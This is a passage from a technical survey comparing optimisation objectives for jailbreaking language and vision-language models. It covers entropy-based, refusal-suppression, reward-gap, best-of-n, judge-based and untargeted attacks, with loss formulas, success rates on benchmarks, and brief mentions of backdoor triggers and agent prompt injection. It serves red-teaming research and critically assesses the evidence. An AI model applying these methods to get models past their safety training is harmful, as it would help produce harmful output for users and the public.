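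Earlier entropy attacks on these models raised entropy at every token of the response. He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Few Tokens Matter*, found that about 20% of the tokens, the ones where the model was most uncertain, had most of the influence on how the output developed. Concentrating the attack on those tokens damaged the meaning of the output about as much as attacking every token.

*Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) summarises the usual explanation, which is that low-entropy tokens mostly complete a phrase or a known fact, while high-entropy tokens are points where the text could go in several directions. After "The man is holding", for example, "a" is nearly certain, but many words could follow it. Another possible reason is that the derivative of the entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability,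 so a loss summed over every position already gets most of its gradient from the uncertain positions.

These attacks started from harmless outputs, so they did not test jailbreaking in the usual sense. In the first version of the paper, 35–49% of harmless outputs became harmful, and the attack produced harmful outputs 17–26% of the time on models it had not been built against. The revised version, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), lowers the 35–49% range to 20–31%, reports 30.2–38.6% for the full attack, and calls the transfer to other models "non-trivial" without giving a figure. Both versions report a success rate of 93–95%, which evidently counts any serious change in meaning. Most successes in the revised version therefore changed the output's meaning without making it harmful.

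The same group then applied the idea to requests that the models refuse. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, found that refusal depends mainly on high-entropy tokens, and that words which would not refuse already have substantial probability there before any attack. Their method raises entropy at these decision tokens and holds the other positions steady to keep the text readable. A loss of this kind has the general form

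$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{t \in D} H(p_t) + \lambda \sum_{t \notin D} d\big(p_t,\, p_t^{0}\big)$$

where $v$ is the altered image, $D$ the set of decision positions, $p_t$ the model's distribution at position $t$, and $p_t^0$ the same distribution before the attack. The function $d$ measures how far the distribution has moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The loss contains no target phrase and no list of refusals.

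On three models and two safety benchmarks, *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* reports success rates competitive with other methods on the attacked model, and consistently better transfer to other models. Adversarial images usually work only on the model they were made with, which He and colleagues attribute to objectives that constrain the response too tightly. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* also loosens the text target to improve transfer, but it regularises the image as well, so its results can't be credited to the looser target alone. In text-only search, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Guiding not Forcing*, identify two superfluous constraints, one on the response pattern and one on the tail tokens, and remove them to improve transfer, whereas an entropy loss drops the target altogether.

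The choice of positions is the most likely reason that raising entropy at several tokens helps with images but not with text, though no experiment has isolated the cause. He et al. raise entropy only where the model is already uncertain and penalise changes elsewhere. Beyer et al. mention no such penalty, and without one a search can raise its score by making the model uncertain in the middle of a phrase, where almost any other word is wrong.

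The inputs also differ. An image has many thousands of values that can each change slightly, so a search can raise entropy at some positions while holding others in place. GCG has only a short string of tokens and swaps one at a time. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*, by Pi, Yang and colleagues, reports that gradient approximations over discrete tokens guide searches poorly and leave them stuck in local optima. A loss with two competing terms would probably make this worse.

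The vision-language models may also have been closer to complying from the start. Llama-2-7B-Chat begins nearly all its refusals with the same few words, so its entropy is low at the point of decision. He et al. found high entropy at that point in the vision-language models, with plausible alternatives already available, so a small perturbation could be enough to change the response. Running their loss on a text suffix, with and without the stabilising term, would show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the input.

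### INFER+ and random search over image layouts

INFER+ uses only the first token's entropy, but its search needs no gradients. In *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2026) began by observing that models refused less often when a request was made more complex by rephrasing it and moving its harmful words into text drawn in the image. When Qwen2-VL still refused, its first token had higher entropy. *Furina* (2026) describes a related unstable region, where small changes to the input make refusal a matter of chance and the model's output becomes more uncertain.

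The attack combines a handwritten template, which splits the request between text and image, with a second prompt whose wording and layout can vary. The search randomly changes a few of the second prompt's settings and keeps the change if it raises first-token entropy over a set of requests. It needs only first-token probabilities, which can come from an open model substituting for the target.

INFER+ succeeded on 88.6% of requests on average over five open models and two benchmarks, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge. On three commercial models, with Qwen2-VL as the stand-in, the average was 84.0%. The results on one of the benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, show how little of this comes from entropy:

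| Model | Template alone | With the second prompt, random settings | With the second prompt, entropy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 44.2% | 62.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.0% | 83.9% | 86.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.4% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| InternVL2 | 81.0% | 88.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 76.5% | 84.0% | 87.4% |

The search adds about 12 points on Qwen3-VL and 2 to 3 points on the other models. Most of the success comes from the handwritten material, and some of the gain from the second prompt may come from having another attempt. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run the same search with a different score, so the comparison is evidence that searching helps, but not that entropy is the best guide. They do report that entropy and success rose together during the search.

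Entropy measured on one model is a poor predictor of which settings will work on another. Zhang and colleagues took the settings found on each of the five models and tested them on the other four. In 9 of these 20 combinations, the success rate was below the average for random settings on the same target. Across all 20, the mean gain over random settings was only about 1 point. Settings found on Qwen2-VL beat random ones on all four other models, while those found on InternVL3.5 did worse than random on three of the four. The high transfer rates are therefore mostly due to the template.

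Defences built for text hidden in images worked on some models. One defensive prompt cut INFER+'s success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 74.5% to 12.6% on Qwen3-VL and from 83.9% to 40.3% on InternVL3.5. A guard model that screens inputs cut the success rates to 34.4% and 51.4%, respectively.

### Suppressing refusals

Entropy search gains nothing by making a refusal less likely than the alternatives. A search that directly lowers the probability of refusals doesn't have this limit, but somebody has to specify what counts as a refusal.

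Zhou and colleagues lower the probability that the target model generates phrases and single words from a list, such as "sorry, i cannot" and "unethical". Simply reversing the affirmative-response objective, which minimises $-\log P$ for a desired phrase, would reward the wrong changes. The reversed loss would be $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a listed phrase, and it has no lower limit. Cutting $p$ from 97% to 55% lowers this loss by 0.57, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1%, when the refusal is already rare, lowers it by 2.3.

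The usual remedy is the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$. This loss drops by 2.7 when $p$ falls from 97% to 55%, but by only 0.009 when $p$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, so a search that minimizes it mainly reduces refusals that are still common.

*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) penalises only one word in the response, "I", because every evasive answer it collected from several models contained that word, though in different positions. In ablation tests, adding the penalty made suffixes faster to learn and more effective on new requests. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that most refusals by vision-language models begin with "I", while unsafe answers often begin with other words such as "To".

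Both lists miss refusals that use unlisted words. Such refusals became more common when Howard and colleagues raised Qwen2.5's temperature, and a search that suppresses only the listed words could also make them more common. The single-word list also penalises harmful answers written in the first person, such as a threatening letter.

Suppressing refusals does not control what the model writes instead, which may be off-topic or useless. This is a reason to keep an affirmative target as well, as Zhou and colleagues do. Still, Beyer and colleagues found that prompt search succeeds mainly by making refusals rarer, which is what suppression aims to do.

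A search can also push down the internal signal that precedes a refusal. Researchers usually locate this signal by running harmful and harmless prompts through a model and subtracting the two average internal states, which gives a refusal direction $d$. If $h_{\ell,t}(q)$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ for prompt $q$, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_{(\ell,t) \in A} h_{\ell,t}(q) \cdot d$$

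over a chosen set $A$ of layers and tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) puts objectives of this kind into GCG and defines four choices of $A$: one layer at one token, one layer at all tokens, all layers at one token, and everything. Each corresponds to a hypothesis about where in the model the refusal signal sits. The supervision that remains is the sorting of prompts into harmful and harmless. Nobody has to write or grade a response.

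So far the measured effect is weak. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for suffixes that move a model's internal state in an anti-refusal direction, using 22 harmful prompts and four models. Without a suffix, the models gave harmful answers to one to three of the prompts. The suffixes raised the rate, but the effect was much weaker than when the same method was used to make a model answer in German. On two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the suffixes worked slightly better with the smallest shift than with the default. Success fell as the requested shift grew beyond the default, partly because the suffix could no longer reproduce it.

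That result is modest, given how well Howard and colleagues' classifier predicted refusal from the same kind of internal state. But the classifier worked on prompts that no search had optimised. An optimised suffix may lower the measured signal without changing whatever causes the refusal.

### The reward gap

The reward gap compares the target model with a reference model, ideally the version that existed before safety training. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, derive it from the standard mathematics of fine-tuning. Such training maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal result scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its reward:

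$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If $Z(x)$ is the sum of the right-hand side over all responses, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone with both models can therefore work out the reward implied by the training, except for the last term. That term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. With a harmless response $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$, and leaving out the constant factor $\beta$, the reward gap is

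$$\Delta(x) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

A positive gap means training has favoured the harmless response more than the harmful one. When the gap is negative, the implied reward is higher for the harmful response. The search looks for a suffix that makes the gap as low as possible.

One fault of the affirmative-response objective is that it rewards suffixes that merely get the attacked model to repeat the target phrase, as in Thompson and Sklar's searches. The reference model can correct for this. The made-up numbers below compare such a suffix with a more useful one.

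| | No suffix | Suffix that weakens refusal | Suffix that invites repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, harmless response | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Reference model, harmless response | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Target model, harmful opening | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Reference model, harmful opening | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Affirmative-response loss | 9.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward gap | 9.4 | −0.2 | 4.1 |

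The affirmative-response loss ranks the repeating suffix first. The reward gap ranks it well behind the other suffix because the reference model also repeats the phrase and the target model still gives its refusal a high probability.

The method needs less labelling than the formula suggests, but it isn't strictly label-free. The harmful response comes from the AdvBench benchmark, which supplies an opening phrase for each request. The harmless response is the target model's own answer to the unmodified request, so nobody has to write it, but the method assumes that this answer is a refusal. The search also needs the probability that the target model assigns to each response, which a hosted service that returns only text doesn't provide.

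Xie and colleagues tested how well the gap predicts whether suffixes written for Vicuna-13B succeed. It separated successful from failed prompts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the affirmative-response loss, and prompts with a negative gap almost always succeeded. However, they counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. This favours the gap because, unlike the affirmative-response loss, it includes the probability of a refusal.

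A second test used five models with a planted backdoor, a secret string that makes the model answer harmfully. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a string, about 40% with another model's string, and nearly 99% with the model's own string. The test's design also partly guaranteed this result. Xie and colleagues obtained the harmful responses by giving the model its own string, so those responses were bound to be likely when the string was present.

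The attack results are better evidence. Xie and colleagues' system, ReMiss, trains a language model to write readable suffixes that lower the gap. An earlier system, AdvPrompter, is trained similarly but with the affirmative-response loss, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the objective. The table gives success rates on 104 AdvBench requests held out from training. Each attempt uses a new suffix and a greedily decoded response.

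| Target model | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | ReMiss, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts | ReMiss, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 49.0% | 87.5% | 98.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% | 48.1% | 67.5% | 94.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 88.5% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 17.3% | 27.9% | 40.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 10.6% |

ReMiss is ahead throughout, and it stayed ahead of AdvPrompter when Llama Guard or GPT-4, rather than the phrase list, judged the responses. The margins are uncertain because when Xie and colleagues retrained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-7B, its ten-attempt rate was 74.0%, more than 13 percentage points below the published figure in the table.

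The search clearly failed on Llama 2. Ten attempts broke 11 requests, 3 more than AdvPrompter did, but the gap stayed positive for every request even with a suffix. The search could not reach the region its theory describes.

In an ablation on the same model, success fell to zero when the search used no reference model and only raised the probability of the harmful response and lowered that of the harmless one. With TinyLlama as the reference, a much smaller model unrelated to the target's training, the ten-attempt rate was unchanged at 10.6%, though the single-attempt rate fell from 4.8% to zero. Xie and colleagues explain that the reference model stops the search from lowering the harmless response's probability without limit, a weakness $\log p$ also has in refusal suppression. But in practice they weight the target model's probabilities far more heavily than the reference model's, so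 the reference terms can offset only a small part of that incentive, and the result remains puzzling. The ablation would also be worth repeating on a weaker target because there were so few successes.

### LIAR and the search as alignment

The same mathematics can describe the model that writes the attack. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *LIAR*, start with an ordinary language model that continues a request $x$ with a suffix $q$, with probability $\rho_0(q \mid x)$. They define a reward $R(x,q)$ as the log-probability that the target model then gives a chosen harmful response. Maximising this reward, with a penalty for moving away from $\rho_0$, gives the ideal suffix writer:

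$$\rho^*(q \mid x) \propto \rho_0(q \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,q)}{\beta}\right)$$

In effect, this applies safety training in reverse to the attacker's model. The penalty keeps the suffixes close to ordinary prose, which makes them harder to detect.

Sampling directly from the ideal writer is impractical, and training a model to imitate it is slow. LIAR instead draws $n$ suffixes from the unmodified model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-$n$ sampling, a standard way to improve a model's answers without retraining it. The writer can be as small as GPT-2, the 124-million-parameter model that Beetham and colleagues used.

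*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the published version, proves bounds under which LIAR approaches an optimal jailbreak as computation grows. This can be slow. The chance that the best of $n$ suffixes ranks in the top share $\epsilon$ of everything GPT-2 generates is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. A hundred suffixes give a 63% chance of reaching the top 1%, but the same chance of reaching the top 0.1% takes a thousand. In practice, LIAR can't find suffixes that GPT-2 would almost never generate, such as the gibberish found by GCG.

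As defined, LIAR needs the probability of a target response, but Beetham and colleagues describe it as fully black-box, using only the text that the target model returns. In that form, the attack sends every suffix to the target and succeeds if any response is unsafe. It doesn't rank the suffixes, so it has no search signal, and harmfulness is judged only in the final test. This makes it close to Best-of-N, except that it leaves the wording of the request intact and adds fluent text after it.

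LIAR reached success rates of up to 99% on Vicuna-7B, but that model is an easy target. Every method in Xie and colleagues' comparison passed 80% on it within ten attempts. According to the 2026 version of the paper, LIAR runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier suffix attacks. Much of the speedup comes from skipping the training phase. Beetham and colleagues use the saved time to make up to 1,000 attempts per request, compared with 10 or 100 for the slower methods, so the target model has to answer many more prompts and someone has to grade many more responses.

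The framework also yields a proposed measure of resistance, called the safety net. Let $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the model that results from training for an unsafe reward $R_{\text{unsafe}}$, and $\pi_{\text{algo}}$ the model that results when the same training has to start from a safety-trained model. The safety net is the difference in the unsafe reward they achieve:

$$\Delta_{\text{sn}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{unsafe}}}\big[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{algo}}}\big[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)\big]$$

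A large value means that safety training still holds the attacker back. If $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the reward used in safety training, Beetham and colleagues prove that the safety net is at most

$$\max_y\big(R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}}\big) - \min_y\big(R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

They treat a higher bound as a good sign and report a correlation in their experiments. But an upper bound limits how much protection a model can have and doesn't guarantee it has any. If the unsafe reward is the safe reward with its sign reversed, the bound is twice the range of the safe reward, however well or badly the training went. The proof assumes safety training reached its optimum, so the bound can't be used to detect a model whose training failed.

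### Access and supervision compared

The table lists what each signal requires from the target model, or from an open model used in its place. The supervision column does not cover choosing the requests or counting successes at the end, both of which always involve judgements of harm.

| Signal | Access needed | Supervision kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at decision tokens (images) | Weights, for gradients with respect to the image | None in the score |
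| First-token entropy in INFER+ | First-token probabilities | None in the score; handwritten templates and rules |
| Probability of refusal phrases | Weights, when GCG does the search | A list of refusals, usually with an affirmative target |
| Probability of the word "I" | Weights, when the search uses gradients | Example refusals, used to choose the word |
| Internal refusal direction | Weights and internal states | Prompts sorted into harmful and harmless |
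| Reward gap | Probabilities of given responses | A harmful opening, a sampled refusal and a reference model |
| LIAR, as defined | Probability of a given response | A harmful target response |
| LIAR, as a black-box attack | Text of responses only | None during the search, because nothing ranks the suffixes |

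## Objectives that use a judge, and how the two kinds compare

Unlike first-token entropy, a judge gives the search information about whether a response was harmful, but this requires generating responses and scoring them.

### Expected harmfulness and its gradient

Geisler and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the average harm score over everything the target model might write in response to a prompt $q$:

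$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid q)}\big[h(y)\big] = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,h(y)$$

$J(q)$ is the expected harmfulness. If the judge is well calibrated, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the response is harmful, then $J(q)$ equals $p$, the probability that one sampled response is harmful.

Raising $p$ also raises $1-(1-p)^n$, so for a single request the best prompt is the same whether the attacker draws one response or 50. But how much a higher $p$ helps depends on the number of responses. Over 50 responses, raising $p$ from 0.003 to 0.045 lifts the chance of success from 14% to 90%, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 adds almost nothing. Further improving a prompt that already works therefore mostly raises ASR@1.

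The sum has far too many terms to compute, so Geisler and colleagues estimate its gradient with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid q)}\big[h(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid q)\big]$$

The search samples a few responses, computes how to change the prompt to make each one more likely, and multiplies each change by the response's harm score. The judge only has to return that score as a number. The result is a gradient of the kind that reinforcement learning normally uses to update a model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the search uses the gradient to pick candidate token swaps in the prompt.

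An estimate from a few samples is noisy. To reduce the noise, the standard leave-one-out version subtracts from each score the average score of the other responses. With $K$ responses, the weight on response $i$ is

$$w_i = h(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} h(y_j)$$

The search then makes responses with above-average harm more likely and the others less likely.

Given an accurate judge and enough samples, expected harmfulness meets Geisler and colleagues' standard of consistency because it is the quantity the attacker wants to raise. They acknowledge in an appendix that the loss their attack computes meets this standard only roughly. The attack computes the loss from at most four responses, which it does not choose purely at random, and scores each relative to the others, so the loss values at different steps are not strictly comparable.

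### Why the search stalls among refusals

If every sampled response is a refusal with a harm score of zero, every weight is zero and the responses provide no information for improving the prompt. This usually happens at the start of the search. In the earlier worked example, the unmodified prompt has a $p$ of 0.003, so four sampled responses are all harmless 98.8% of the time, and finding a harmful one takes 333 responses on average. A judge that gave intermediate scores might help, but the HarmBench judge that Geisler and colleagues used scores nearly everything close to 0 or 1.

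Their practical version therefore uses only one random response, along with the greedy response, the most likely harmful response found so far (once there is one) and a "seed". The seed is normally the benchmark's affirmative phrase, continued by the target model. The phrase always gets a score of at least 0.5, even if the judge gives it zero. They also subtract a small constant from every weight, so that a batch of only refusals pushes the search away from them instead of leaving it where it is.

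If the affirmative phrase scores 0.5 at the start and both the greedy and the random response are refusals, their formula gives the phrase a weight of about +0.47 and each refusal about −0.20. The search then raises the probability of the phrase and lowers that of the refusals the model has just written. This is close to Zhou and colleagues' combination of an affirmative target with refusal suppression, except that the refusals come from the model instead of a list. The judge has almost no influence until the target model produces something harmful.

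In one run on Llama 3 8B, that happened at step 7, when the random response was harmful and the search kept it. By step 17, the greedy response was harmful too. The affirmative phrase became more likely at first, then less likely as the search moved to harmful responses that the model had generated itself.

### What the judge added to GCG

Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on 200 HarmBench requests, counting only greedy responses. They used two search methods, GCG and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). PGD lets each position in the prompt hold a blend of tokens during the search and then rounds the blend to real tokens.

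| Model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, judge-based | PGD, affirmative | PGD, judge-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The judge-based objective is ahead in every row. Only the 5-point gain for PGD on Llama 2 is small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The GCG runs used the same judge to guide the search and to count successes, which may inflate the judge-based figures.

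An ablation on Llama 3 8B added the responses one at a time. With the affirmative phrase alone, the success rate was 0.35. Adding a random response gave 0.36, and letting the model continue the phrase gave 0.34. The rate rose to 0.56 when the search also kept the most likely harmful response found so far, and to 0.73 when it included the greedy response. So sampling did not help until the judge was used to identify harmful responses for the search to reinforce. Part of the last increase may come from optimising the greedy response, because the final test counted only that response.

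Within each GCG step, the objective mattered more for choosing among token swaps than for proposing them. When swaps were chosen using the judge-based objective, proposals from the affirmative gradient were good enough, and even random proposals beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. This suggests that searches without gradients can get much of the benefit.

On an undefended model, a better target phrase can achieve nearly as much as a judge-based objective. With phrases that AdvPrefix selected for Llama 3 8B, the affirmative-response objective reached 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the judge-based objective with the standard phrase. Combining the judge-based objective with the AdvPrefix phrases gave 0.81. But AdvPrefix uses a judge to select its phrases, so this approach still relies on judgements of harm, made before the search.

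### Surprise as a reward

First-token entropy and expected harmfulness look unrelated, but their gradients have the same form. The derivation is new here, although the algebra is standard in reinforcement learning. Write $p(v)$ for the probability of first token $v$ among the allowed tokens, and differentiate the entropy with respect to the prompt:

$$\nabla H = -\sum_v \nabla p(v)\,\log p(v) - \sum_v \nabla p(v)$$

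The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Replacing $\nabla p$ with $p\,\nabla \log p$ in the first sum gives

$$\nabla H = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[-\log p(v)\;\nabla \log p(v)\big]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient with $-\log p(v)$ in place of the judge's harm score. In information theory, that quantity is called the surprise of the token, and it is large when the token was unlikely. An entropy search is therefore a REINFORCE search that scores each response only by how unlikely its first token was.

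The worked example shows when this is a good substitute. Suppose the search can change only the first token's raw scores $z_v$, while a fixed share $c(v)$ of the responses that open with token $v$ is harmful. The derivative of the expected harmfulness can then be set beside the entropy derivative given earlier:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v} = p(v)\big(c(v) - J\big), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = p(v)\big(-\log p(v) - H\big)$$

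As before, one opening always leads to a refusal, and each of the other three leads to a harmful response a tenth of the time. A positive number in the table means that raising that token's score improves the objective.

| Probability of the refusing opening | Harm: refusing opening | Harm: each other opening | Entropy: refusing opening | Entropy: each other opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −0.003 | +0.001 | −0.13 | +0.04 |
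| 0.55 | −0.025 | +0.008 | −0.32 | +0.11 |
| 0.25 | −0.019 | +0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.009 | +0.003 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

While the refusal is the most likely opening, both objectives push in exactly the same direction, lowering its probability. The entropy objective stops once all four openings are equally likely, and beyond that point it would raise the refusal's probability again, whereas the judge-based objective would continue to lower it.

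In the first row, the entropy objective also has a practical advantage because one pass of the model gives its exact gradient, and unlikely tokens always have high surprise. A search that instead estimates the harm gradient from ten random responses gets zero 97% of the time.

The agreement depends on harm being spread evenly over the alternatives. If all the harmful responses began with just one of them, the judge-based objective would favour that token and slightly discourage the other two, while the entropy objective would still treat all three alike. If all four tokens began refusals, the harm derivative would be zero and the entropy derivative would not change. A judge can also reward changes later in the response, which first-token entropy does not measure.

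### Expected harmfulness as a moving target

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, connect expected harmfulness with the other familiar objective, the likelihood of a target response. They define a distribution that reweights the model's own responses by how harmful they are:

$$\pi(y \mid q) = \frac{P(y \mid q)\,h(y)}{J(q)}$$

Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by $J(q)$ then gives

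$$\nabla \log J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log P(y \mid q)\big]$$

At any given prompt, the best way to raise expected harmfulness is to increase the probability of harmful responses the model might already write, weighting each by its current probability and its harm. The affirmative-response objective does the same with one fixed phrase in place of responses drawn from $\pi$, and its faults come from that substitution.

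Xu and colleagues argue that sampling from $\pi$ avoids the early phase in which nearly every response is harmless, because every sample from $\pi$ is harmful by construction. But if 0.3% of responses are harmful, collecting one by ordinary sampling takes 333 draws on average. The identity therefore replaces the problem of weak gradients with one of rare samples, and Xu and colleagues accept that direct sampling is difficult when harmful responses are rare.

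Their attack, OPUR, replaces $\pi$ with constructed targets. It attacks agents, which are language models that use tools, and succeeds when the agent calls a particular tool or picks a particular product. OPUR samples several runs of the agent, inserts the name of the tool or product where the model was already relatively likely to write it, and searches for a suffix that makes the edited runs more likely. This search uses no judge. Despite its derivation, OPUR is a target-response method whose targets adapt to the model.

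The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1-8B with one agent run per task. UDora is an earlier attack that also inserts a target into the agent's reasoning. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful instructions, while the other two benchmarks hide the attack in material the agent reads.

| Benchmark | GCG | Judge-based GCG | UDora, sequential version | OPUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 37.5% | 50.6% | 61.9% | 75.0% |
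| InjecAgent | 30% | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| WebShop | 0% | 6.7% | 18.3% | 26.7% |

Geisler and colleagues' objective beats plain GCG on AgentHarm, WebShop and InjecAgent, so its advantage is not limited to chat. OPUR clearly leads the next-best method only on AgentHarm. The WebShop percentages imply that OPUR succeeded on 16 of 60 tasks and UDora on 11, and on InjecAgent OPUR leads judge-based GCG by only 2 points.

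Much of OPUR's success seems to come from sampling several runs per step. With one run instead of three, its success rate fell to 56.8% on AgentHarm and 5.0% on WebShop, below UDora's on both.

### An untargeted attack is not a label-free one

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, first released in 2025, drop the fixed opening phrase and maximise the probability that a judge classifies the response as unsafe. Their objective is "untargeted" because it does not require particular wording in the response, but it is not label-free because it depends on a judge throughout.

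Text is discrete, so the search can't pass a gradient from the judge's verdict back to the prompt. Huang and colleagues instead alternate between two stages. The first takes the target model's current response, usually a refusal, and adjusts it numerically until the judge classifies it as unsafe, with a penalty for moving too far from the original meaning. The second adjusts the prompt to bring the model's output closer to the edited response. The second stage therefore has a target, which the search generates and keeps revising. The judge and the target model divide text into different tokens, so the method also has to translate the adjustment from one vocabulary to the other.

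Huang and colleagues prove that solving both stages solves the original problem if one treats tokens as continuous and the target model can produce the edited response. Neither condition is guaranteed in practice. The first stage also resembles a standard way of fooling a classifier, which is to follow its gradient until its verdict flips, so that judge might be the only one to rate an edited refusal as unsafe.

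The results suggest that the attack does more than exploit errors in its own judge. GPTFuzzer, a small classifier, guided the search. Both GPTFuzzer and the HarmBench classifier, which was not used in the search, counted the successes. After 100 steps on each of 100 AdvBench requests, the success rate according to the HarmBench classifier was 86% on Llama 3 8B, 65% on Qwen3-8B, 89% on Mistral 7B, 92% on Vicuna 7B and 60% on Gemma 2 9B. GPTFuzzer's figures were within 3 points of these. Replacing GPTFuzzer with any of three other judges during the search changed the success rates by at most 10 points.

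The lead over other attacks is less consistent. On 100 HarmBench requests, success rates measured with the HarmBench classifier ranged from 40% to 89%, and at least one competing method did better on three of the five models. The limit of 100 steps also hurts methods that improve slowly, such as GCG, which usually runs for several hundred. Huang and colleagues stop their own search as soon as its judge gives a response a high score, so they keep a prompt that has already worked once.

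COLD-Attack is a more informative comparison. It is a gradient search that aims for an affirmative phrase, and the untargeted attack borrows its decoding method. On Llama 3, COLD-Attack averaged 52.5% over the two classifiers after 8.1 hours, while the untargeted attack averaged 85.5% after 6.9 hours. GCG took 42.8 hours to reach 46%. So a judge-based objective need not be slow if the search avoids scoring hundreds of candidates at every step.

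### ECHO and a test that changes only the score

Most comparisons between objectives also change something about the search, but *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search the same. Its attack rewords a request by substituting, inserting, deleting and swapping words, sends each version to the target model and keeps the versions whose responses score highest. The attack needs only the text of the responses.

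The score comes from HarmSig, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by Wu and colleagues. Three larger models rated 29,744 responses from real jailbreak attempts, and HarmSig learned to predict their average rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A continuous score lets the search rank two failed attempts, which a yes-or-no verdict can't do. HarmSig is thus heavily supervised, although all its labels come from other models.

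Wu and colleagues then replaced HarmSig with other scores in the same search, on 100 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Score used in the search | Success rate | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% | 0.06 |
| Share of the request's words in the response | 2% | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of an affirmative phrase | 8% | 0.25 |
| HarmSig | 59% | 0.79 |

This is the most direct evidence that a judge makes a better search objective than an affirmative phrase, but it probably overstates how much better. The attack stores the responses it receives and submits the highest-scoring ones at the end, so HarmSig both guides the search and picks the best of up to 1,000 responses. A random score helps with neither. The random search may have produced harmful responses but had no way to pick them out for submission. Counting a run as a success if any of its responses was harmful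 would isolate the effect on the search.

The search method mattered about as much as the score. With HarmSig held fixed, the success rate ranged from 5% with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to explore, to 59% with the full method.

Wu and colleagues tested ECHO on all 520 AdvBench requests and five models. When they counted the best of the 25 stored responses, ECHO succeeded on 75% to 89% of requests, depending on the model. With only the top response, the rate fell from 82% to 53% on Gemma 3 12B and from 89% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B. HarmSig picked even that top response from an average of 877, so these rates are not comparable with ASR@1 for a fresh sample. Prompts found on open models transferred poorly to GPT-5.4, where 10% of requests succeeded with 25 prompts each.

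Nobody has run the same experiment with first-token entropy, which would fit easily into ECHO's search as long as the target model's first-token probabilities are available.

### Computation and access

Based on Beyer and colleagues' estimates of computation per step, 250 steps of judge-based GCG take as much computation as sampling about 98,000 responses, compared with 23,000 for plain GCG. The first five steps of an entropy search take less computation than two judge-based steps.

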